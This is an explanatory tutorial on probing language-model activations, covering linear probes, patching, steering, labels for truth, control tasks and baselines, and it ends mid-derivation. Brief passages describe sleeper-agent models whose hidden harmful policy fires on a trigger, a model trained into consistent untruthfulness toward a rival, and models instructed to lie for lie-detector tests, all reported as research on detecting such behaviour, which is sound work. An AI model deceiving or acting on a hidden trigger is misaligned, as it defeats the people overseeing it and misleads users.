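# Locating a value inside a language model with probes, and testing whether truth probes track truth

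## What it means to find a value inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers for each word, and simple statistical tools can recover recognisable quantities from them, such as the year a person was born or whether a sentence is true. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train on these numbers while the model itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word for linear classifiers fitted to each layer of image-recognition networks, which they compared to thermometers placed at many points. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed similar work on language since 2015 and singled out the question of whether the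 model uses the information a probe finds, since early studies had largely assumed that it does.

### Tokens, layers and activations

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the name "Pietro Mennea" may come out as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (5,120 of them in Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer holds an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block computes an update that the model adds to the vector. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, lightly adapted:

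x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ − 1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector of token i after layer ℓ, a(i, ℓ) is the output of the attention block, and m(i, ℓ) is the output of the MLP block. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block has several heads. Each head computes a weight for every token it can draw on, then adds a weighted mix of what those tokens' vectors contain to the current token's vector. The MLP block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In these models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the question "In what year was Karl Popper born?", the vector at "Karl" therefore contains nothing about "Popper", and the last token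 of the name is the first that can draw on the whole name. Geva and colleagues concentrated on that position for this reason.

Researchers call the running sum at each token the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, where information added by one layer persists until a later layer removes it. An activation is a vector the model computes at a given layer and token, and a site is a layer together with a token position. A 20-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 960 sites in the residual stream alone, and the same value may be readable at many of them.

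### Three things that go by the name of a stored value

People say that a model "stores" a value in at least three situations, and a probe means something different in each.

The value may be a fact in the weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model can continue with "Apple", though that word isn't in the prompt. Geva and colleagues traced how this happens in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on queries that the models answered correctly. Early MLP blocks add information related to the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. When the researchers converted that vector into a ranking of vocabulary items, close to half of the top fifty in the later layers were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the list included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. Attention then carries the attribute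 needed to complete the prompt to the prompt's last token. Blocking attention from that token to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The fact is always in the weights, but it enters the activations only during a run, at particular tokens and from some layer onwards, so a probe on activations can find it only there.

The value can also come from the prompt, in which case the model carries it forward. Suppose a text begins "The spare key is in the blue drawer" and ends, some sentences later, with "so look for the key in the". The weights don't store the answer, so information about the word "blue" has to move from its own token to the last one. Attention heads can move it because, as Elhage and colleagues describe, they read from the residual stream of one token and write to that of another. Recovering "blue" with a probe at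 the last token shows that information about the colour has reached that position, whereas recovering it at the token "blue" shows almost nothing, because that token is the word itself.

The third case is an intermediate result, which the model computes on the way to something else. Suppose a model is asked whether Karl Popper was over thirty when the Second World War began. It might work out that he was 37, a number that appears in neither the question nor the yes-or-no answer, or it might rely on some looser association between his name and the period. Finding the age with a probe does not necessarily show that the model computed it. If every prompt in the dataset concerns the same war, age is just 1939 minus the birth year (give or take a birthday), so any activation that lets a linear probe read the birth year will also let it read the age, whether or not the model ever does the subtraction.

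### The linear probe and its score

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For an activation h of length d and a numerical target such as a year, its prediction is

ŷ = w · h + b, where w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

The weight vector w and the constant b, called the bias, are all that the probe has to learn. For a yes/no label the same sum goes through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so that the result can serve as a probability:

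p(yes) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To fit the probe, a researcher records the activation at one site for many labelled inputs and adjusts w and b until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Alain and Bengio note that for classifiers of this kind the problem is convex, so the optimisation can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best fit. On Llama 2 13B a linear probe has 5,121 adjustable numbers. With a thousand people in the training set, an unregularised regression of that size can generally fit any set of years, even random ones, so only its predictions for people outside the training set count as evidence.

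Dividing w by its length gives a direction, a unit vector in the space of activations. An activation's component along this unit vector is how far the activation extends in that direction, and the probe's sum is this component, rescaled and shifted. This makes linear probes convenient for later experiments, because researchers can use the same direction to read activations and to edit them.

For yes/no labels, many studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If a probe gives three true statements the scores 2.1, 0.4 and −0.3, and two false statements 0.1 and −1.5, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5, and a value of 0 means that the probe separates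 the classes perfectly but with the sign reversed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't detect a badly placed threshold. If all the scores on a new dataset shift upwards by ten, a probe can label every statement true and still have an AUROC of 1.

### Decodable, located, causally used

Llama 2 answers 1902 when asked what year Karl Popper was born. One might make three increasingly strong claims about that year and the model's activations.

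The weakest claim is that the year is decodable at some site, meaning that a probe at that site can predict birth years for held-out people. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found that birth years could be decoded from the activation at the last token of a person's name. They note that if different prompts produce different activations, then anything one could work out from the prompt could also be worked out from the activation, given a powerful enough probe. For example, anyone with an encyclopaedia can use the name "Karl Popper" to look up 1902. A successful linear probe shows that the year is easy to extract from the activation. It does not show where the model gets its answer from, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added, and a year that is readable after layer 12 will often still be readable after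 layer 20.

Claiming that the value is located at a site requires evidence that the answer depends on the activation there, which probe accuracy can't provide. The standard evidence comes from activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on the same question about Charles Darwin, born in 1809, and save the activation at the last token of his name in some layer. The researcher then runs the Popper question and replaces the activation at the last token of Popper's name in that layer with the saved one. If the answer changes from 1902 to 1809, and the same exchange at other sites leaves it at 1902, then whatever determines the answer passes through that site.

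But the exchange swapped everything at once. Darwin's activation presumably carries his name, nationality and profession along with any year, and later layers might use his identity to look the year up. In that case, the model might not use the probe's direction at all. To show that the model causally uses the direction, the experimenter has to change the activation only along that direction and see the answer move as the encoded value predicts, to later years for a push one way and earlier years for a push the other way. A push that only makes the output incoherent does not count. Heinzerling and Inui ran this kind of test too, and pushing along some of their directions changed Llama 2's answer for Popper's birth year to 1929 and then to 1957.

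Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same gap in terms of causal inference, using a model's refusals of harmful requests as their example. If a layer's activations predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. Something in an earlier layer could influence both the activations and the refusal, so that the two are correlated without one causing the other. Interventions rule this out, but they support only an effect under the conditions tested. They don't show that the experimenter has found *the* mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new prompts.

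Negative results need the same care. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that, after reward training, never answered truthfully in episodes with a rival, although a linear probe still recovered the true answer with a perfect score. Adding the probe's direction to the activations left the rate of truthful answers at zero, in 1,000 episodes per condition. Because the rate was already zero before the intervention, the test could only have detected an increase, so it does not establish that the model leaves the information unused. Tests that erase a value and look for changes in behaviour are also hard to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that behaviour may stay the same after erasure because the model holds the information redundantly or reaches the same output by another path.

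For some purposes, decodability is enough. Barez and colleagues cite work on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful policy that they follow when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular year. A simple linear detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. Such a detector only has to flag the right cases, so it doesn't matter whether the model computes anything with the direction the detector reads, at least as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

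### Four properties behind a "truth" label

Everything a probe can be said to find depends on what its labels recorded. Heinzerling and Inui trained on the birth year that the model gave, right or wrong, where they could have used the year in a reference work. With truth the choice is harder, because four properties compete for the name:

- **The truth of the statement.** This is a fact about the world, and the model does not come into it.
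- **The model's default belief.** This is what the model consistently says as its ordinary assistant self when it has no incentive to say otherwise.
- **The answer it was told to give.** A prompt may ask for correct answers, for lies, or for the views of some character.
- **The correctness of its own output.** This compares what the model in fact said with the world.

A few cases with one simple topic show how they come apart.

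| Statement and situation | Statement | Default belief | Instruction calls for | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia"; asked to answer correctly | true | true | "True" | "True", correct |
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia"; asked to answer correctly | false | false | "False" | "False", correct |
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia"; told to lie, and complies | true | true | "False" | "False", incorrect |
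| "Sydney is the capital of Australia"; asked to answer correctly, but the model has the fact wrong | false | true | "False" | "True", incorrect |

In the first two rows, the statement's truth, the model's belief and the instruction all agree, and the output is correct. A probe trained only on rows like these could be tracking any of the three, and testing it on more such rows would not show which. The lie in the third row separates the instruction from the other two. Separating belief from truth requires cases like the fourth row, where the model is mistaken.

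Real activations can carry several of these properties at once. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, a truth direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 while the model was instructed to deceive. Probes in the study also predicted the "True" or "False" that the model had been told to output.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a working definition of default belief. The experimenters sampled five answers to each question under a helpful-assistant prompt, took the consistent answer as the model's belief, and counted any later response that contradicted it as a lie. They discarded the questions the assistant got wrong, which makes sense for their purpose, because they wanted to know whether a detector can recover a belief the model demonstrably has while it plays a character who says the opposite.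 However, this removes every case in which the model's belief is false, so the data can be used to distinguish a probe for belief from a probe for the role, but not from a probe for truth.

People most easily confuse correctness of the output with the other labels, perhaps because a model's answer looks like a report of what it represents internally. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asks models whether one thing causes another, then asks the same questions with cause and effect swapped. For each question, it compares a linear probe's reading of the activation with the model's ordinary yes-or-no answer from the same run. Its central claim is that models can encode the direction of causation and still fail to express it in the answer. When this happens, a correctness label would mark the activation "wrong" even though a probe can read the right answer from it.

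## Fitting a probe for a chosen value

To probe for a value, a researcher has to choose which inputs to run, which to hold back for testing, which tokens and layers to read, and which kind of linear fit to use. Most of these choices come up in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, in which Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted probes for the locations of places and the dates of people, works and events. The models they probed are now old, but later researchers have reused their data.

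### Building the dataset

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets from public sources, each with between 19,838 and 39,585 entries. They left out places and works whose Wikipedia articles had few readers, because a model is unlikely to learn the date of a song that few people mention.

The rest of the prompt should stay the same as the value changes, or at least vary independently of it. In one study, about a quarter of the world place names ended in a region, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so a probe at the last token would have been reading the word "Iowa". The researchers rewrote such names as "Iowa's Dallas County". Attention can still carry information about Iowa to the last token, but the probe no longer gets it from the token itself. Rewording can't fix every problem. Songs, films and books were unevenly spread over the years in the same study's data, so a probe could improve its estimate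 of a release date just by distinguishing songs from books. When the value comes from the prompt, like the colour of the drawer with the spare key, the researcher can write each text twice, changing only the colour.

The test set needs new entities, not just new prompts about entities in the training set. Suppose the data contain five questions about Karl Popper, four of them in the training set. The probe can learn to recognise Popper and return his birth year, 1902, for the fifth, which doesn't show how well it would work on someone absent from the training set. Splitting by entity can still leak information. A probe trained on several Queen songs can predict the decade of another from the band's name, so Gurnee and Tegmark put all the works of one creator on the same side of the split, and did the same with New York buildings that belong to one complex. Control tasks, which give the entities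 random labels, measure how much a probe can still memorise.

### Choosing the token

For a named entity, researchers usually take the last token of the name. For a value that describes a whole sentence, they can use the final full stop instead. Gurnee and Tegmark tried both the last word and an added full stop on headlines, and the probe did notably better on the full stop. They suggest that the model collects a summary of the sentence there. It may also help that the full stop is the same token every time, whereas the activation on a headline's last word also encodes the meaning of that word.

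A third option is to average the activations over all the tokens, which suits long texts where the value could appear anywhere. But if one token in twenty carries the value, averaging shrinks that token's contribution to a twentieth. A probe fitted to averages also doesn't show which token carried the value.

Explicitly asking the largest model for a location or release date before giving the name made little or no difference to the scores. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them, so a value that is easy to read from a bare name may be harder to read in the middle of other text.

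### Choosing the estimator

The common estimators all produce a weight vector w but optimise different quantities. In the table, H holds one activation per row and y holds the labels. For the two regressions, both have their averages subtracted. μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes. Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in an activation vary together among examples with the same label. The researcher chooses the penalty λ.

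| Estimator | Weight vector | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | w = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy | numerical values, with far more examples than dimensions |
| Ridge regression | w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy | numerical values in most other cases |
| Logistic regression | the w and b that minimise −Σᵢ[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖², where pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b) | yes/no labels |
| Mean difference | w = μ₁ − μ₀ | yes/no labels with few examples, or a direction for steering |
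| Linear discriminant | w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | yes/no labels, with enough examples to estimate Σ |

Least squares has a unique solution only if there are more examples than dimensions in the activation (4,096 in Llama 2 7B and 8,192 in the 70B version), and it fits a good deal of noise unless there are many times more. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, with strength λ. With a single input number, the weight is w = Σhy / (Σh² + λ), so the penalty shrinks the weight strongly if the input barely varies and very little if it varies a lot. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression and chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a fit to all the others.

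Logistic regression needs a penalty too. With more dimensions than examples, some w usually separates the classes perfectly, and without a penalty the weights grow without limit as the fit pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. The mean difference requires no optimisation, which keeps it stable on small datasets, but it ignores how activations vary within each class. The linear discriminant corrects for this through Σ⁻¹, which turns the direction away from dimensions where both classes are noisy. Least squares on 0/1 labels gives the same direction, though the vector's length may differ. None of these formulas accounts for how the model's later layers use the activation, so a direction that predicts well can still be a poor one to push the activation along.

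### Gurnee and Tegmark's results

The study covered three sizes of Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and six smaller models from the Pythia family. Its main score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing the average. The table shows scores on held-out entities for linear probes 60% of the way through the layers.

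| Dataset | Value | Entries | R², Llama 2 7B | R², Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | latitude and longitude | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | latitude and longitude | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | latitude and longitude | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
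| News headlines | publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Non-linear probes with 256 hidden units improved on these scores slightly or not at all, so a linear probe recovers nearly all the information about place and time that these larger probes can recover from the activations.

A probe can score well on the world map even if the model contains no map. Suppose the activations only record which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe can then give each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, and do the same for longitude. It will put every town at the centre of its country and score well, though the geography comes entirely from the labels. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries from training. For each entity, they measured the share of entities whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than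 its own prediction was. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. For the 70B model, withholding countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put a withheld country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. Withholding a century of historical figures barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119). The researchers call the geographical result weak evidence for coordinates in the model, since categories that cross national borders could also produce it.

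They also found single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's direction. Fixing one such neuron at different values in Llama 2 7B changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. This suggests that the model uses some information about time, but the evidence comes from one neuron and three examples, and the experiment did not change activations along the probe's own direction.

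Later work has extended the finding and made it less surprising. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) decoded the positions of objects in the night sky from models with around 100 billion parameters, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees, and checked that the result was not a by-product of a flat map. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace such structure to how often words occur together. For instance, how often two months appear in the same text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that such symmetries determine the geometry in simple word-embedding models, and their predictions also match large language models. Gurnee and Tegmark offered their maps as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics. That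 argument now looks weaker because word statistics alone can produce such maps, though those statistics reflect real calendars and distances.

### Reading a layer curve

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a separate probe at every layer. Scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The date is easiest to read at the layer with the highest score, but the model may store or use it at a different layer.

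Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, measured the release year's readability and influence in Llama 2 7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's songs, films and books. Readability again levelled off about halfway through the 32 layers. Modell then steered the model by adding a vector representing a target year to the activation at the last token of each title, and recorded how often the model completed a sentence about the release date with a year close to the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade. Its effect fell sharply after layer 15 and had vanished by layer 20, although the year remained about as readable as before.

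A likely reason is that attention had already copied the year from the title to the end of the prompt. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, observed this with weekdays in models of similar size. Information about the day moved to the final token at layers 15 to 17, and interventions on the original token stopped working at those layers.

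A probe can also decode a value at a layer where the model doesn't use it. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) probed models that were predicting the next symbol in sequences from a hidden random process. They could decode relevant quantities in early layers that the later computation bypassed. If a probe fails at a site despite plenty of data, a layer curve can rule that site out, at least for linear reading. The curve can also suggest where to try an intervention, but the intervention is still needed to test whether the model uses the value there.

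The best-scoring site in a sweep tends to look better than it is, because some of the hundreds of sites will score well by luck. Researchers should therefore choose the site using one set of held-out entities and report its score on another.

### Values that do not lie on a line

A linear probe with a single output assumes that the value increases along one direction. For weekdays this is false, because Sunday comes just before Monday. Suppose the activations for the seven days lie evenly spaced on a perfect circle, and a researcher numbers the days from 0 to 6 and fits a straight probe by least squares:

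| Day | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Probe's prediction | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The activations identify the day exactly, but the probe puts Monday after Wednesday and has an R² of 0.66. From the R² alone, the probe would seem to be reading a noisy value moderately well.

Engels and colleagues solved this by changing the target. Their circular probe first reduces the activations to their top five principal components, the directions along which they vary most. It then fits two linear outputs to cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7), where k is the day number. The two outputs are the coordinates of a point, and the angle of that point gives the day. Months work the same way, with 12 in place of 7. The probe is still linear, but it projects the activations onto a plane instead of onto a line, as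 the straight probe does.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, moved the activation to another day's point on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has a circle for weekdays but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can use it.

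Numbers combine a line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix applied to the list

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)], with periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The researchers call this shape a generalised helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. In GPT-J, the strongest principal component rises almost linearly from 0 to 99, so a linear probe would do well on that range but miss the circles. A probe fitted on that range would probably fail on larger numbers, because the strongest component jumped at 100 when the researchers included numbers up to 360.

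To see which aspects of the shape matter, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran additions with the wrong first number, then replaced its activation with either the right number's real activation or a fitted version of it, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The real activation raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21 and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix raised it by 5.16, less than the 6.65 from an equal number of principal components. Which aspect of the shape matters therefore depends on the task, and sometimes a straight direction is enough. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, represents numbers on a curve but compares them along a single linear direction.

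When the shape is unknown, a method can learn it along with the probe. Modell's Manifold Probe looks for a function f of the value z, such as the year, that a linear probe can predict well. It minimises

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w · hᵢ − b)² + a penalty on large w + a penalty on sharp bends in f

with f scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so that it can't collapse to a constant. The procedure then repeats, and each new f must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For release dates in Llama 2 7B, the best f was close to the year itself, but the probe found several more. Together they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and the corresponding functions for US places picked out many individual states. Those are category features of the sort that Gurnee and Tegmark had worried about, and they sit alongside the coordinates.

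Some other quantities also have curved representations. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a running count of characters whose representation follows a curve in six dimensions. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model reads numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the best direction for reading out the distribution's mean rotates as the mean changes.

A fitted curve also passes through places where the researcher has no data. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that the weekday circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested that interpretation in Llama 3.1 8B. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy",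 moved it about as far. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the model's predicted departure hour for a train, whereas an equally large push off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model seems to have seven separate states arranged in a ring, so a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday need not represent midnight or anything else.

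### Reading activations without labels

Probes need labels, and they find only the values that a researcher thought to look for. The simplest alternative, often called the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's own final step to it:

softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation, W_U is the matrix that gives each vocabulary token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Geva and colleagues produced their list of words for "Iron Man" by projecting activations onto the vocabulary in this way. The method works well in late layers but less well in earlier ones, where activations don't yet share the final layer's coordinates. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output, but it often shows that output early instead of the intermediate steps.

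In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ they compute a matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

which records how a small change in the activation at token t shifts the final-layer activations at t and every later token t′, averaged over tokens and a thousand prompts. Replacing h with J_ℓ h in the previous formula gives the Jacobian lens, a ranking of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. With J_ℓ equal to the identity matrix, it reduces to the logit lens.

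In one example, the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. At a token inside the word "crookedly", the lens's top entries included "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". Neither number appears in the prompt or the copied sentence. The directions the lens finds also affect what the model reports. The researchers split concept vectors into a part made up of lens directions, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped one concept for another in the lens part, the new concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

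The method can list only concepts that have a single token, so it could not show the year 1902 whole in Llama 3.1 8B, where numbers above 999 take more than one token. It doesn't show how the listed concepts relate to one another. Its output in the first third of the layers is mostly noise, and the researchers could not make sense of some later output either. The list can also omit a property that the model is using. When the prompt asked for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" was not among the top entries. It appeared there only when the prompt asked for the part of speech.

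Patchscopes avoids the single-token limit by using the model to describe its own activations. The researcher copies an activation into a second prompt, such as one that asks for a description of a placeholder word, and lets the model continue in ordinary text. The answer can be a phrase or a whole sentence, but it may have no basis in the activation. Even a correct answer of 1902 doesn't show that the activation contained the year, since the model may have recalled it from Popper's identity during the second run.

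## Checking that the probe reads the model and not its own training

Trained probes raise much the same doubt as Patchscopes. They learn from thousands of correct answers, and may learn enough to score well even if the model has computed nothing of interest.

A probe can memorise words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a probe that learns to label the vector for "walk" as a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. With enough adjustable numbers, a probe can store thousands of such pairs, which raise its score whenever the same words appear in the test set. Splitting the data by entity prevents this leakage, but the input may still reveal the value. Gertrude is an old-fashioned name and Kayleigh a recent one, so a probe that picks up only first names will predict birth years better than chance.

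### Random labels

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the examples and repeat the whole procedure, including the search over layers and tokens. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the activations, so a probe at any one site should score near chance on held-out data. If it does clearly better, test labels are leaking into the training. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high the best of several hundred sites can score by luck.

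Shuffling doesn't detect memorised words, though. It gives two occurrences of "walk" different labels, so the probe gains nothing by recognising the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead drew one random label for each word and gave it to every occurrence of that word. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which label goes with which word. They then defined

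selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 words in context and four possible labels. A linear probe gets 900 right on the real task and 500 on the control task, so its selectivity is 90 − 50 = 40 points. A larger probe gets 920 and 880 right, for a selectivity of 92 − 88 = 4 points. Suppose 900 of the test words also occur in the training set. A probe that memorised perfectly would get those 900 right on the control task and guess about a quarter of the other 100 correctly, so the ceiling is 92.5%. The larger probe's 88% is close to that ceiling, so memorisation could also account for most of its score on the real task.

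Hewitt and Liang's own results look much like this. They probed the first layer of ELMo, an early language model from 2018, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags:

| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

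The large non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 points on the random ones. Dropout, then the most common way to regularize such probes, did not reliably make them more selective, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

If no entity appears in both the training and the test set, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's data, a probe can do no better than chance on the control task, so selectivity adds no information. A useful control must then assign random labels by a property that training and test examples still share, such as the country a place is in. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the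 same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they pick up more than position.

High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe got its score by memorising words. But the model may still not have computed anything, since a word's initial vector may already carry the label. When selectivity is low, Barez and colleagues conclude only that one can't tell what the probe relied on. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to selectivity itself in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They argue that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task best, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a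 language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem with a method that learns a prompt to make the model itself output the label. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study attributes this conflict to the assumption that activations can't help with random labels, which is wrong because activations identify the word.

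### Untrained models and text baselines

To find out what the model's training contributed, researchers fit the same probe to a model with random weights. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but put untrained layers on top. A linear probe still reached 96.3%, against 97.2% for the first trained layer. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used a similar design, and their scores show what each part adds:

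| Label | Word vectors alone | With random layers | With trained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |

For parts of speech, layers with random weights provide two thirds of the gain over word vectors. These layers mix in information about neighbouring words, which the probe learns to use. For types of phrase, most of the gain comes from training the language model.

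If a probe scores clearly higher on a trained model than on its untrained copy, the architecture alone can't explain the score. Training has made the label easier to read, though perhaps only by strengthening something correlated with it. Similar scores don't show that training made no difference. ELMo's second layer scored 96.6%, barely above the untrained layers, but its selectivity was 31.4 points and theirs was 20.6. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe must be relying on something training produced.

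A text baseline predicts the label from the input text alone, without the model, using word counts or a fixed vector for each word. For birth years, it could be a regression on the tokens of the name. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a Google model from 2018 whose vectors depend on context, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. Knowing the fastText vector cuts it to 0.39 bits, and knowing the BERT vector cuts it to 0.23. BERT did worse than fastText in Turkish (0.36 bits against 0.23) and better in only five of eleven languages. Most words are usually the same part of speech, so high accuracy on this task is poor evidence that a model analyses sentences. On grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but by at most 12% of the original uncertainty.

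A method can beat a baseline by chance just because it has more numbers to work with. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) tried to match snapshots of a small network, taken from separate training runs, that would respond alike to a change in training. Fifteen measurements of each snapshot seemed to do this 16.1% better than two simple ones, the size of the weights and the loss. Truong then made placebos by shuffling between runs only the part of the fifteen measurements that the two simple ones didn't predict. Of these placebos, 30% did at least as well as the real measurements.

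A text baseline rules out only explanations that are no more complex than the baseline. A regression on the tokens of "Karl Popper" can't predict his birth year, 1902, unless he was in its training data. But a second language model used as the baseline could predict it, and then the probe on the first model might show no advantage.

### How much information, and how accessible

Pimentel and colleagues turn this into an objection to probing in general. They define the information that activations R hold about a label T as

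I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once one knows the activations. The model computes R from the sentence S and nothing else, and processing can lose information but not create it, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If different sentences always produce different activations, one could in principle work back from R to S, so no information is lost either, and

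I(T; R) = I(T; S)

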